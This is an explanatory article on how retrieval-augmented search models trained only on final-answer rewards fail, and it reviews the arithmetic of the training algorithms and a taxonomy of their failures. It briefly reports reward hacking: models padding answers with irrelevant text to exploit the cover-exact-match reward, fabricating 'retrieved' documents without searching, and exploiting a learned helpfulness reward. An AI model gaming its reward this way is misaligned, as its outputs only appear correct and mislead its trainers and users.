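# How retrieval-augmented reasoning models fail when only their final answers are rewarded

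## How a model learns to search when only its final answer is rewarded

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using retrieved documents as well as what it learned in training. The model's own knowledge has gaps and goes out of date, so a RAG system adds a retriever, which uses the question as a search query and fetches a few passages from a collection such as Wikipedia. The model reads these passages and then writes its answer. Standard RAG retrieves only once per question, and *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the passages may be irrelevant, or relevant but insufficient.

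One search is usually not enough for a multi-hop question, which needs two or more facts, usually from different documents. For example, to find out where the singer behind a certain perfume was born, you have to learn from a first search who the singer is before you can write a second query about the singer's birthplace.

Since early 2025 researchers have been training search models, which are language models that alternate between reasoning, issuing search queries and reading the results before they answer. They are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest design uses an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. This is easy to set up because it needs only questions with known answers,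 and it works better than one might expect. However, the resulting models also fail in recurring ways, which He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, sort into three types: answering without enough evidence, reasoning wrongly from sufficient evidence, and giving a final answer that contradicts the model's own sound reasoning.

### The questions

Four sets of multi-hop questions recur in this research. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA (or 2Wiki) and MuSiQue draw on Wikipedia or its companion database Wikidata, and crowd workers helped build them. In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, 12,576 from 2Wiki and 2,417 from MuSiQue. These sets come with context documents for each question, but Chen and colleagues discarded the documents and had the model search Wikipedia instead. The fourth set, Bamboogle, has 125 questions,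 written by hand, that each require two facts and were too hard for a popular internet search engine to answer directly. Each question is worth 0.8 percentage points, so small differences in score mean little.

The baselines in Jin and colleagues' experiments give a sense of the difficulty. Without search, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, gave exactly the reference answer to 18.3% of HotpotQA questions, 25.0% of 2Wiki, 3.1% of MuSiQue and 12.0% of Bamboogle. One round of retrieval raised HotpotQA to 29.9% and Bamboogle to 20.8%, but raised MuSiQue only to 5.8% and lowered 2Wiki to 23.5%.

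### One trajectory, step by step

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: reasoning, queries, retrieved passages and final answer. In Search-R1, the prompt tells the model to put its reasoning between think tags, any query between search tags, and its final answer between answer tags. When the model writes a closing search tag, the software pauses it, runs the query, pastes in the top three passages between information tags, and lets the model continue with everything so far as context. The attempt ends when the model writes a closing answer tag or has taken four actions, where a search and an answer each count as one. If the model produces neither a search nor an answer, the software inserts a message that the action was incorrect and needs a rethink.

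Jin and colleagues print a trajectory in which the model must find the city and state where the singer behind Curious, a women's fragrance, was born. The reference answer is McComb, Mississippi. The model first reasons that it needs to identify the singer, and searches for "Curious fragrance information". The retrieved passage attributes the fragrance to Britney Spears. The model then reasons that it needs her birthplace, searches for "Britney Spears birthplace", and retrieves a passage giving it as McComb, Mississippi.

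At this point the model has sufficient evidence, meaning that the correct answer can be inferred from the retrieved text and its reasoning. It still runs a third search, for the location of McComb, before answering correctly. Jin and colleagues interpret this search as self-verification, but it looks more like confusion than checking, because the reasoning just before it lists the city and state of "McComb, Mississippi" as something the model still needs to find. The extra search did not lower the reward, which depends only on the final answer. Jin and colleagues also trained the same base model by reinforcement learning without a search engine, and that version identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston.

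Training for the early search models excludes retrieved passages from the loss, the quantity that a training update minimises. An update makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in successful attempts more probable, but a trajectory also contains retrieved tokens that the model didn't write. Including them would push the model towards reproducing Wikipedia text. Search-R1 uses an indicator that equals 1 for generated tokens and 0 for retrieved ones, so only generated tokens count towards the loss. The retrieved passages still affect what the model writes next because they remain in its context.

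This masking raised the seven-billion-parameter Search-R1's average exact-match accuracy from 0.343 to 0.431 over seven test sets (the four above and three of simpler questions). The three-billion-parameter version's average rose from 0.262 to 0.303. Jin and colleagues call the advantage consistent, which is slightly too strong, because the smaller model did marginally better without masking on MuSiQue and, by two questions, on Bamboogle.

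### Scoring the final answer

An outcome reward needs a rule for comparing the model's answer with the reference answer. Exact match gives 1 if the two are the same string and 0 otherwise, usually ignoring case and punctuation. Cover exact match gives 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the model's answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is twice the number of words in common, divided by the total number of words in both answers. For the reference answer "McComb, Mississippi", the three rules give the following scores.

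| Model's final answer | Exact match | F1 | Cover exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| McComb, Mississippi | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| McComb | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| She was born in McComb, Mississippi | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Jackson, Mississippi | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each of the three metrics has a flaw. Exact match rejects a correct answer written as a full sentence, and F1 gives that sentence the same score as the wrong city. Cover exact match accepts any answer that contains the right words, however long it is, and models learn to exploit this. When *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used it as the training reward, the model often produced long answers that surrounded the correct one with irrelevant material.

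Song and colleagues also compared all three rules as rewards for the same Qwen model. Average cover exact match on HotpotQA, 2Wiki and Bamboogle was 60.6% after training on F1, 59.5% after training on cover exact match, and only 39.7% after training on exact match. They blame the strictness of exact match. But the exact-match model was close behind on HotpotQA (62.0% against 65.4%), and nearly all of the gap came from 2Wiki and Bamboogle. Search-R1 also trained on exact match without this problem, so strictness can't be the full explanation.

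The scoring rule also affects how many answers count as failures. Chen and colleagues thought exact match was too strict for open-ended search, so they added an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether an answer means the same as the reference. Their best seven-billion-parameter model scored 22.3% on MuSiQue by exact match and 33.4% by the judge. If the judge is right, the model answered about 11% of the questions correctly but in different words from the reference.

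### Three early systems

Search-R1, R1-Searcher and ReSearch all appeared in March 2025. They used the approach of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that had learned to work through hard problems largely from rewards on its final answers. This approach was attractive for search because teaching a model by imitation takes many good example trajectories, which are expensive to collect.

Search-R1 has the simplest reward of the three, giving 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Jin and colleagues gave no credit for correct formatting because the models kept to the tags anyway. They avoided using a trained neural network as the scorer because of the extra computation and because large-scale training is sensitive to the form of the reward. They trained on questions from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, a set of simpler queries. The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431, compared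 with 0.304 for one-round RAG, but reached only 0.196 on MuSiQue. Search-R1 remains a standard point of comparison. In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026) measure their method against it and describe exact match as the typical reward in the field.

R1-Searcher splits training into two stages. In the first, on just 350 questions, the model receives 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct format, and the answer doesn't count. In the second, on 8,148 questions, the search reward is removed and the reward is the answer's F1 score, minus 2 if the format is wrong. Strictly speaking, the search reward is an intermediate reward, given for something before the final answer, although Song and colleagues call the whole method outcome-based. It seems to have been necessary for one of their models. When they skipped the first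 stage with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, it stopped searching entirely and answered straight away. They also adopted the strict format rules in response to a failure, after the model had been writing its own "retrieved" documents without issuing a query.

ReSearch sets the reward to the answer's F1 score when that score is above zero. An answer with no words in common with the reference earns 0.1 if the format is correct and nothing otherwise. Chen and colleagues trained models of seven and 32 billion parameters on 19,938 MuSiQue questions and tested them on all four sets. In one trajectory from training, a model was asked who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's party operates. Its first search returned pages about a different Martín Ramírez. The model wrote that it had made a mistake, revised the query, concluded that Pech belonged to Mexico's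 Labor Party, looked up the election and correctly named Andrés Manuel López Obrador. Chen and colleagues fairly present this as self-correction that nobody had designed in. However, the passages they print from the second search mention the Labor Party but not Pech. They shortened those passages, so the link may have been in the part they cut, but the reward did not depend on whether the passages supported the answer.

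### From reward to update

A reward by itself doesn't say how to change the model. ReSearch, and a variant of Search-R1, use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the current model makes a group of G attempts, five in both of these systems. Each attempt receives a reward r, and its advantage is its distance from the group's average reward, in standard deviations:

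$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

*DeepDiver* (2025), another paper on training models to search, explains that attempts that beat the group's average get a positive advantage and the others a negative one. Training then makes the tokens the model wrote in an attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The training objective keeps these changes small by clipping how far an update can move each token's probability and penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model. With an outcome reward, every query, every line of reasoning and the final answer in an attempt receive the same advantage.

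Suppose a model makes five attempts at the perfume question under an exact-match reward. The attempts here are invented.

| Attempt | What happens before the answer | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds the singer and her birthplace | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +1.22 |
| B | Finds no evidence and guesses | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +1.22 |
| C | Finds the singer but not her birthplace | Kentwood, Louisiana | 0 | −0.82 |
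| D | Finds nothing | Houston, Texas | 0 | −0.82 |
| E | Finds both facts and concludes "McComb, Mississippi" | Britney Spears | 0 | −0.82 |

The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so a right answer gets an advantage of 0.6/0.49 and a wrong one gets −0.4/0.49. The update reinforces the lucky guess in B as much as the sound work in A. It also discourages the useful first search in C, and the queries and reasoning in E, which were right until the last line, as much as it discourages D, which found nothing. Adding ReSearch's 0.1 for correct format would make the rewards 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would give the same five advantages.

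In some respects, training reinforces the guess more strongly than the sound attempt. Search-R1's version of GRPO averages over the tokens that the model wrote in each attempt, so short and long attempts carry the same total weight. If B is a fifth as long as A, each of its tokens gets five times the weight. A correct guess also gets a larger advantage when most other attempts fail. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation inflates advantages on questions where nearly all attempts are right or nearly all are wrong. If B were the only correct attempt of the five, its advantage would be +2.0, and the four failures would get −0.5 each.

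Search-R1's default algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward from a partial attempt, so the advantage can vary within an attempt. With the settings that Jin and colleagues chose, each token's advantage reduces to the final reward minus the prediction at that point. The reward still depends only on the final answer. Here too, a lucky guess might even receive a larger advantage than a correct answer backed by evidence, because a good predictor would predict a lower reward for an attempt with no evidence.

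Guesses are usually wrong, so one group of five does not show that outcome rewards teach guessing. If searching leads to the right answer half the time and guessing one time in ten, then over thousands of groups the attempts that search receive higher advantages on average. The good queries in E also appear in attempts that end with the right answer, and are rewarded there. This is consistent with the training records of Search-R1 and ReSearch, in which the number of searches per attempt rose during training. The strength of the effect must depend on how often guesses are right, and the no-search baselines suggest that this varies widely, from 3.1% on MuSiQue to 25.0% on 2Wiki.

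Averaging can help only when the rewards within a group differ, however. If all five attempts are right, or all five are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of the advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes this constant in its account of the algorithm. The advantage is then zero, and the question contributes only the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The model therefore gets no outcome signal from five attempts that all found both facts but made a mistake in the last line, or from five lucky guesses.

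Groups of attempts that are all right or all wrong are common when questions are very easy or very hard. If a model gets a question right one time in twenty, a group of five attempts will be all wrong about 77% of the time, and a group of sixteen about 44%. Questions roughly that hard are normal in this field. More than half of the questions in R1-Searcher's second training stage had taken an untrained model over 20 attempts to get right. When Song and colleagues replaced the hard questions with easier ones, the trained model searched less and scored 58.8% on average instead of 60.8%.

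*DAPO* (2025), a widely used refinement of GRPO, discards uniform groups and samples more questions until the batch is full. This avoids wasted computation, but the model learns nothing from the discarded questions, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding them biases training towards questions of medium difficulty. It proposes making more attempts at the hard questions instead, so that at least one attempt is likely to succeed.

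## The three failures and how often each was found

A search model can fail while gathering evidence, reasoning about it, or writing down the answer. In insufficient retrieval, the model answers before it has enough evidence. On the perfume question, it might find out that the singer is Britney Spears, then name a city without looking up her birthplace. In faulty reasoning, the model has enough evidence but misreads it or draws a wrong inference, for instance by taking the city where Spears grew up for the city where she was born. In an answer-reasoning mismatch, the model reaches the right conclusion in its reasoning but gives a different final answer, as in the invented attempt where it concluded "McComb, Mississippi" and answered "Britney Spears".

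He and colleagues identified these types by studying one model's mistakes. The model was Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which has three billion parameters and had already been tuned to follow instructions. They trained it with GRPO on the 8,148 questions from R1-Searcher's second stage, 4,561 from HotpotQA and 3,587 from 2Wiki. The model went through the questions once, making five attempts at each, and its retriever returned five passages per query from a 2019 copy of English Wikipedia. The reward was presumably the answer's F1 score, as in the rest of the paper.

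They then gave the trained model 500 test questions from 2Wiki, which had supplied part of the training data, and 500 from MuSiQue, which had not. It answered 261 of the 2Wiki questions correctly (52.2%) and 93 of the MuSiQue questions (18.6%).

### When the evidence became sufficient

To sort the 1,000 trajectories, He and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an LLM judge. It decided whether the correct answer followed from the question, the model's reasoning and the retrieved passages taken together. Each trajectory then went into one of three categories, depending on when the evidence became sufficient:

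- **Good thinking:** the correct answer could be inferred only at the final reasoning step, after the last search.
- **Overthinking:** the correct answer could be inferred before the final step, so the model went on searching when it didn't need to.
- **Underthinking:** the correct answer could never be inferred, and the model answered anyway.

The names are a little misleading. "Good thinking" means only that the model stopped searching at the right moment. Its reasoning may still be bad and its answer wrong. "Underthinking" suggests that the model stopped searching too early, but it also includes cases where the model searched sensibly but the retriever returned nothing useful.

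The paper also gives a formal version of the definitions, which has a small gap. A trajectory with $n$ searches is a sequence $R_1, D_1, \ldots, R_n, D_n, R_{n+1}$, where $D_i$ is the set of passages from search $i$ and $R_i$ is the reasoning just before that search. In good thinking, the answer can be inferred only at $R_{n+1}$, and in overthinking, it can be inferred at some $R_i$ with $i < n$. Neither definition covers a trajectory where the answer can first be inferred at $R_n$, just before the last search. The Search-R1 trajectory about the perfume is such a case, because it has three searches and the answer was available at $R_3$. It is overthinking under the definition in words, which the counts probably follow, since the three categories add up to exactly 500 on each set.

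| Answers | Good thinking | Overthinking | Underthinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki, right | 232 | 13 | 16 | 261 |
| 2Wiki, wrong | 89 | 25 | 125 | 239 |
| MuSiQue, right | 80 | 13 | 0 | 93 |
| MuSiQue, wrong | 96 | 31 | 280 | 407 |

Insufficient evidence accounts for most of the wrong answers on both sets: 125 of 239 on 2Wiki (52.3%) and 280 of 407 on MuSiQue (68.8%). The model had sufficient evidence for the other 114 on 2Wiki (47.7%) and 127 on MuSiQue (31.2%). The counts show that the text of the paper, which He and colleagues posted on 30 July 2025, swaps these last two percentages, giving 48% for MuSiQue and 31% for 2Wiki. The error remains in the 6 August revision.

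When the model had sufficient evidence, it answered wrong more often on MuSiQue (58% of 220 questions) than on 2Wiki (32% of 359). These errors make up a smaller share of the MuSiQue total because there were so many retrieval failures, not because the model reasoned better. As a share of all 500 questions in each set, wrong answers with sufficient evidence are about equally common (23% on 2Wiki and 25% on MuSiQue), while wrong answers without it rise from 25% on 2Wiki to 56% on MuSiQue. MuSiQue is both harder and absent from the training data, so the study can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity.

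Overthinking is uncommon, with 38 trajectories on 2Wiki and 44 on MuSiQue, but the model is often wrong when it overthinks. On 2Wiki it was wrong in 25 of the 38 cases (66%), compared with 28% of the good-thinking cases. On MuSiQue it was wrong in 70% of overthinking cases and 55% of good-thinking cases. Two explanations fit these counts equally well. Extra searching may cause errors, perhaps by burying the useful passage under irrelevant ones, or the model may not notice that it already has the answer, which would make it likely both to keep searching and to answer wrongly.

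### Right answers without evidence

On 2Wiki, 16 of the 261 right answers (6%) lacked sufficient evidence, as did none of the 93 on MuSiQue. Under GRPO's arithmetic, an outcome reward could reinforce such lucky guesses. If the proportions were similar during training, the great majority of rewarded attempts were supported by evidence. However, these counts come from the end of training, and guesses may have made up a larger share of right answers at the start, when the model was worse at searching.

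The zero for MuSiQue is suspiciously low. In the baselines that He and colleagues report, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model answering without search matched the reference answer exactly on 3.6% of MuSiQue questions. At that rate, about ten of the 280 unsupported answers would be right. Questions for which the model found no evidence are probably harder than average, so fewer than ten would be reasonable, but zero is odd, possibly because the judge saw the model's reasoning as well as the passages. If the model recalled a fact from its original training and wrote it into the reasoning, the judge may have counted that as evidence.

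He and colleagues don't say which scoring rule they used to decide which answers were correct in these counts. Elsewhere in the paper, a plain GRPO baseline scored 46.4% on 2Wiki by exact match and 54.0% by cover exact match, and the 52.2% here lies between the two. Correct answers that a strict rule rejected for their wording would mostly be counted among the errors with sufficient evidence. For example, He and colleagues present "Stafford, in Staffordshire" as a correct response to a question whose reference answer is "Staffordshire", but exact match would reject it.

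### Five types of error

The sufficiency judgement separates retrieval failures from the rest, but not errors in the reasoning from errors in the last line. To tell these apart, He and colleagues read trajectories by hand and sorted the errors into five types, which group into the three failures as follows.

| Type of error | Share of wrong answers | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts irrelevant text as being about the right thing | 30.2% | Insufficient retrieval |
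| Stops with only part of the evidence | 22.1% | Insufficient retrieval |
| Reasoning departs from the evidence | 16.4% | Faulty reasoning |
| Reasoning uses the evidence but draws a wrong conclusion | 25.6% | Faulty reasoning |
| Reasoning is right but the answer is wrong | 5.7% | Answer-reasoning mismatch |

Insufficient retrieval therefore makes up 52.3% of the wrong answers, faulty reasoning 42.0% and answer-reasoning mismatch 5.7%.

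In the example of irrelevant text, the model was asked where the founder of Leister Technologies was born. It searched for the founder and chose Louis Leitz, who founded Esselte Leitz, a different company with a similar name. It answered Ingersheim, where Leitz was born. The query was sensible, so the retriever may be partly responsible, but the model also failed to detect that the company was the wrong one.

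In the example of the model stopping too early, the question is where the father of John de Ferrers, 1st Baron Ferrers of Chartley, was buried. The model linked de Ferrers to a Sir Humphrey Ferrers of Tamworth Castle and answered "Tamworth Church", but the reference answer is Staffordshire. This looks much like the Leister error, since the model again followed the wrong person. The two types are hard to tell apart, but both count as insufficient retrieval, so the 52.3% figure doesn't depend on which type an error is assigned to.

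In the example of a reasoning error that departs from the evidence, the model had to name the father-in-law of Gaius Rubellius Blandus, a Roman. It found that Blandus had married Julia, a granddaughter of the emperor Tiberius, but answered Tiberius instead of Julia's father. The reference answer is Drusus Julius Caesar.

In the example of a wrong conclusion from usable evidence, the model had to say which of two films, *Nasib Si Labu Labi* and *Solo Per Te Lucia*, had the director who was born first. The search returned the evidence needed to answer. The model gave 1936 as the birth year of P. Ramlee, who directed the first film, and 1923 for Franco Rossi, who directed the second, but it compared the years incorrectly and concluded that Ramlee was born first.

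The paper's clearest mismatch between reasoning and answer comes from a separate set of case studies. The question was whether Dennis E. Nolan or Humberto Anguiano was born first. The model found that Nolan, a United States Army general, lived from 1872 to 1956, and that Anguiano, a Mexican pentathlete, was born on 2 November 1910. In its last line of reasoning, it gives both birth years and concludes that Nolan was born first, but its final answer is Humberto Anguiano.

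### How many cases the percentages rest on

He et al. don't say how many trajectories they labelled by hand or which test set they came from, but the percentages for the five types probably describe 2Wiki alone. The two types of insufficient retrieval add up to 52.3% and the other three types to 47.7%, which are exactly the shares of insufficient and sufficient evidence among the 239 wrong answers on 2Wiki. The corresponding shares are 68.8% and 31.2% for MuSiQue, and 62.7% and 37.3% for the two sets pooled.

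If so, the nearest whole numbers of cases are 72, 53, 39, 61 and 14, in the order of the table. These add up to the correct totals of 125 with insufficient evidence and 114 with sufficient evidence. But each count gives a percentage slightly different from the printed one. For example, 14 cases out of 239 would be 5.9% rather than 5.7%. Also, according to the paper, the authors reviewed only wrong answers with sufficient evidence, but the table of error types includes those with insufficient evidence too.

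If this inference is right, the figure for answer-reasoning mismatch rests on about 14 trajectories, and sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 9.6% of wrong answers on 2Wiki. There is no estimate for MuSiQue, because nobody divided its 127 wrong answers with sufficient evidence into faulty reasoning and mismatch. The ranking of the failures on 2Wiki is more certain than their exact shares, because mismatches would have to be several times more common than the labels indicate to be about as common as either of the other two.

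### Doubtful labels

The labels are a bigger concern than the sample size. The paper gives one example of each of the five types, presumably chosen because they are clear, but several don't fit their labels well.

The worst example is the one for answer-reasoning mismatch. The question was which of two films, *Girls School Screamers* and *Lucky Numbers*, had the director who died earlier. The model found that John P. Finnegan, who directed *Girls School Screamers*, died in 2007 and that Nora Ephron, who directed *Lucky Numbers*, died in 2012. It concluded that the director of *Lucky Numbers* died earlier, which contradicts those dates, and then answered *Girls School Screamers*, which agrees with them. The reference answer is *Lucky Numbers*. The model's answer does contradict its conclusion, but the reasoning is wrongly labeled as correct. The conclusion matched the reference answer only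 because the model got the comparison backwards. The category has about 14 cases, so a few more like this one would noticeably change the rate.

The de Ferrers question has a different problem, which is that the appendix describes it inconsistently. When the question appears again among the case studies, the model settles on another wrong man, Roger Ferrers of Fiddington in Gloucestershire, and answers Fiddington. He and colleagues call this a guess made without sufficient evidence in the main text of the appendix, but their caption to the same case says the model had retrieved sufficient information. The printed trajectory supports the main text, because its summaries describe the retrieved passages as unrelated to the correct father, Robert de Ferrers, 6th Earl of Derby, whose burial place was a priory at Stafford. The caption is probably a mistake, but the counts depend on the same distinction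 between having and lacking sufficient information.

The Blandus case may also be misclassified under that distinction. In the longer version of the trajectory, the model writes that it needs to find out who Julia's father was, but its next query asks about Blandus's wife again. The printed parts of the passages describe Julia as a granddaughter of Tiberius but don't name her father. A model trained with the paper's own method searched for "who was Julia Livia's father" and found Drusus at once. The omitted parts of the first model's passages may have named him too. If they didn't, this is insufficient retrieval followed by a bad guess, which would show that a single trajectory can contain two failures, even though the five types allow only one label for each.

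The example about the two film directors also has a flaw, though a smaller one. Both years in the model's reasoning, 1923 and 1936, are wrong, since P. Ramlee was born in 1929 and Franco Rossi in 1919. If the retrieved passages gave the right years, the model misread them, and the case belongs under reasoning that departs from the evidence. The broader label of faulty reasoning still applies, because 1923 comes before 1936 whatever the true dates are.

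The reference answer in the Leister case, which gives the founder's birthplace as Wilhelmshaven, is doubtful. According to a company history (Leister, 2024), Karl Leister started the firm in 1949 at his parents' house in Solingen. The Karl Leister born in Wilhelmshaven is a clarinettist who was eleven or twelve that year. Whoever or whatever produced the question seems to have confused the two men. The model's answer of Ingersheim is still wrong, but a model that had found the real founder's birthplace would probably have been marked wrong too. The 2Wiki questions made up 44% of the training set, and if some of them contain similar mistakes, the outcome reward occasionally penalised sound work.

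The broad result still holds. In the Nolan case and the arithmetic error about the two directors, the model clearly had the facts it needed and still failed, and a great many labels would have to be wrong to account for 114 such errors on one set and 127 on the other. But the boundary between insufficient retrieval and faulty reasoning is less certain than percentages with a decimal place imply, and the paper reports no check of how often two people would assign the same label.

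### No count from before training

He and colleagues present the failures as a limitation of outcome rewards. Their counts can't establish that, because they include only errors made after training. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct might have stopped searching too early, or contradicted itself in its last line, just as often before it received any reward.

The paper's accuracy figures show that training removed many errors. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model that was given a search tool and instructions, but not trained to use the tool, had an exact-match score of 10.4% on 2Wiki and 1.4% on MuSiQue. The plain GRPO baseline scored 46.4% and 16.2%. The failures that remain after training may be the ones that the reward hadn't yet corrected, or training may have reduced some failures and made others worse. Overall accuracy is compatible with both explanations.

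The training itself may also have gone badly. In the paper's later experiments, the average answer reward under plain GRPO fell sharply partway through the run and only partly recovered. He and colleagues attribute the collapse to questions on which all five attempts were right or all five were wrong. They don't say whether the model they diagnosed came from that run, but it had the same size, training questions and stated settings. Some of its mistakes could therefore come from an unstable run rather than from rewarding only final answers.

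The study also covers only one small model with one retriever. A larger model would presumably make fewer mistakes like putting 1936 before 1923, and a better retriever might have returned the right company for Leister. The proportions could therefore be quite different with another model or retriever.

To find out what the reward contributed, one would have to sort the untrained model's errors the same way, using the same questions and retriever, and then compare copies trained with different rewards. He et al. did train models with additional rewards for evidence and reasoning, under the name TIRESRAG-R1, but they report the models' accuracy and a few selected cases, not a new count of the three failures.

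## Three explanations of why the models fail

The counts by He and colleagues show what goes wrong in a trained search model, but not why. Some researchers blame the outcome reward, because it gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound attempt. Others think an outcome reward is good enough and look for the cause in small models, weak retrievers, poor exploration or unstable training. Researchers in a separate line of work question whether a language model's answer comes from its written reasoning at all. If it doesn't, an answer that contradicts the reasoning is less surprising.

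### The reward carries too little information

He and colleagues object that outcome rewards give no feedback on the quality of individual intermediate steps. A model may therefore learn a bad way of reasoning, or reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, add that such rewards are sparse, because they arrive only once per attempt, and make exploration inefficient, because the model has to finish an attempt before an early mistake has any consequence. They also describe "gradient conflict", in which a mistake near the end of an attempt leads training to discourage the correct steps before it.

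This matters most for multi-hop questions, where each query may depend on the result of the previous one. *StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a single score for the whole attempt as inadequate for such questions. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which dynasty the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. A search found that the king was Naratheinkha and that a man called Narathu was a king of the Pagan dynasty, but not that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. This gave the model two of the three facts it needed, but it would get no reward for finding them if its final answer was wrong.

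Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the argument most precisely in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*. A search model has to find evidence and then use it, and they point out that you can't tell from one score which of these steps produced the result. They call this credit conflation. In their analysis, they count an attempt as having found evidence if any retrieved passage contains the reference answer. This test is rough, because the same words can appear in an irrelevant passage.

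Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the $n$ attempts at a question find evidence, that a share $a$ of these are right, and that a share $b$ of the other attempts are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward for the whole group is $pa + (1-p)b$. The average for the attempts with evidence is $a$, which is higher by $(1-p)(a-b)$. There are $np$ such attempts, so their advantages add up to

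$$\sum_{\text{evidence found}} \hat{A}_i = \frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\sigma}\,(a-b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu and colleagues call $a-b$ the grounding gap. When evidence makes a right answer much more likely, the gap is large and training favours the attempts that found it. The gap shrinks if the model often guesses correctly without evidence, or often misuses the evidence it has. It can even become negative, and training then discourages the attempts that found evidence, taken as a group. In the five invented attempts at the perfume question, the gap is 1/2 − 1/3, but one more lucky guess would make it 1/2 − 2/3. The equation covers only the total advantage. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the full update also depends on the individual tokens.

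Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, value good reasoning both for accuracy and because users rely on it to follow how the model broke down a question and reached its answer. They want each query to address a gap that the reasoning has identified, the reasoning after a search to use the results properly, and the answer to follow from the last piece of reasoning. An outcome reward does not check any of these three requirements. They also hypothesize that neglecting the intermediate steps lowers accuracy.

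The reward is a less convincing explanation for answer-reasoning mismatches than for the other two failures, because an outcome reward does penalise this mistake, even if it also penalises the sound reasoning.

### The reward is adequate and the failures have other causes

Jin and colleagues chose a plain outcome reward for Search-R1 partly to avoid the complexity of scoring each step. They also kept problem-solving advice out of the prompt so that they could observe what the model learned without it. They followed the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had run into reward hacking, and did not train a neural network as the scorer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines reward hacking as a model exploiting flaws in the reward function to get high scores without doing what people intended, and reports that it happened with a learned reward model for helpfulness.

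The DeepSeek-R1 developers also tried process reward models, which score intermediate steps, and gave up on them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists their reasons. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. They also thought that scoring steps with a model would inevitably lead to reward hacking, and the scorer would have needed a retraining pipeline.

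These are good reasons for caution, but they apply more to some intermediate rewards than to others. An LLM judge that scores the quality of reasoning might reward text that merely sounds careful. A reward that checks retrieved passages against a question's annotated evidence gives the model much less to exploit. Steps are also easier to define in search than in general reasoning, because each query is a natural step.

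Jin, Yoon and colleagues argue in a later paper, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025), that a separate reward for retrieval is unnecessary. A query that retrieves relevant passages makes a right answer more likely, so the outcome reward already favours good queries. An additional reward might even do harm by restricting the model to a narrower way of searching than it would otherwise learn. They proposed this explanation after a retrieval reward failed to help consistently in their experiments, and they didn't test it separately. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the argument requires the grounding gap to be large, so the two groups disagree partly about a measurable quantity.

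If the reward is adequate, the failures must have other causes. A small model may misread a passage or compare two dates wrongly. A weak retriever may return nothing useful, and Jin, Yoon and colleagues argue that this leads the model either to search less or to send many more queries. A model that is bad at following instructions may never get the query format right, which leaves it with no successful searches to learn from. Training can also become unstable, as it did in Search-R1's longer runs with GRPO.

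#### Dead ends

*REX-RAG* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes how poor exploration can stop a model from learning. The model becomes confident in a conclusion before it has enough evidence, so it stops looking. Jiang and colleagues call it a dead end when this happens on every attempt at a question and all the answers are wrong. GRPO then has no outcome signal from the group to correct the habit.

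Jiang and colleagues found that when a model was told to reconsider a failed attempt, the revised attempt was often only a slight variation on the original. Early in training, more than 85% of training questions were dead ends for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model that used this kind of self-reflection.

Their own method, REX-RAG, keeps the exact-match reward and makes the attempts more varied. It cuts off a failed attempt where the model gave its wrong answer, inserts a short hint suggesting a different line of reasoning, and lets the model continue from there. It does this to an attempt with reward $r$ with probability $p(1-r)$, where $p$ is now a fixed setting between 0 and 1. The model didn't write the hints and would rarely have produced these attempts unaided, so the method discards the least likely attempts and reweights the rest before updating the model.

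All the attempts in a group can be wrong for reasons other than overconfidence. The retriever may never have returned the right passage, or the model may not yet have learned how to call the search tool, which is especially likely early in training. The outcome reward may also be at fault even when attempts reach dead ends. A reward for partial evidence could distinguish wrong attempts that made progress from those that made none, so the group would provide a signal. Changing the reward and changing the attempts are both reasonable responses.

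### The written reasoning may not produce the answer

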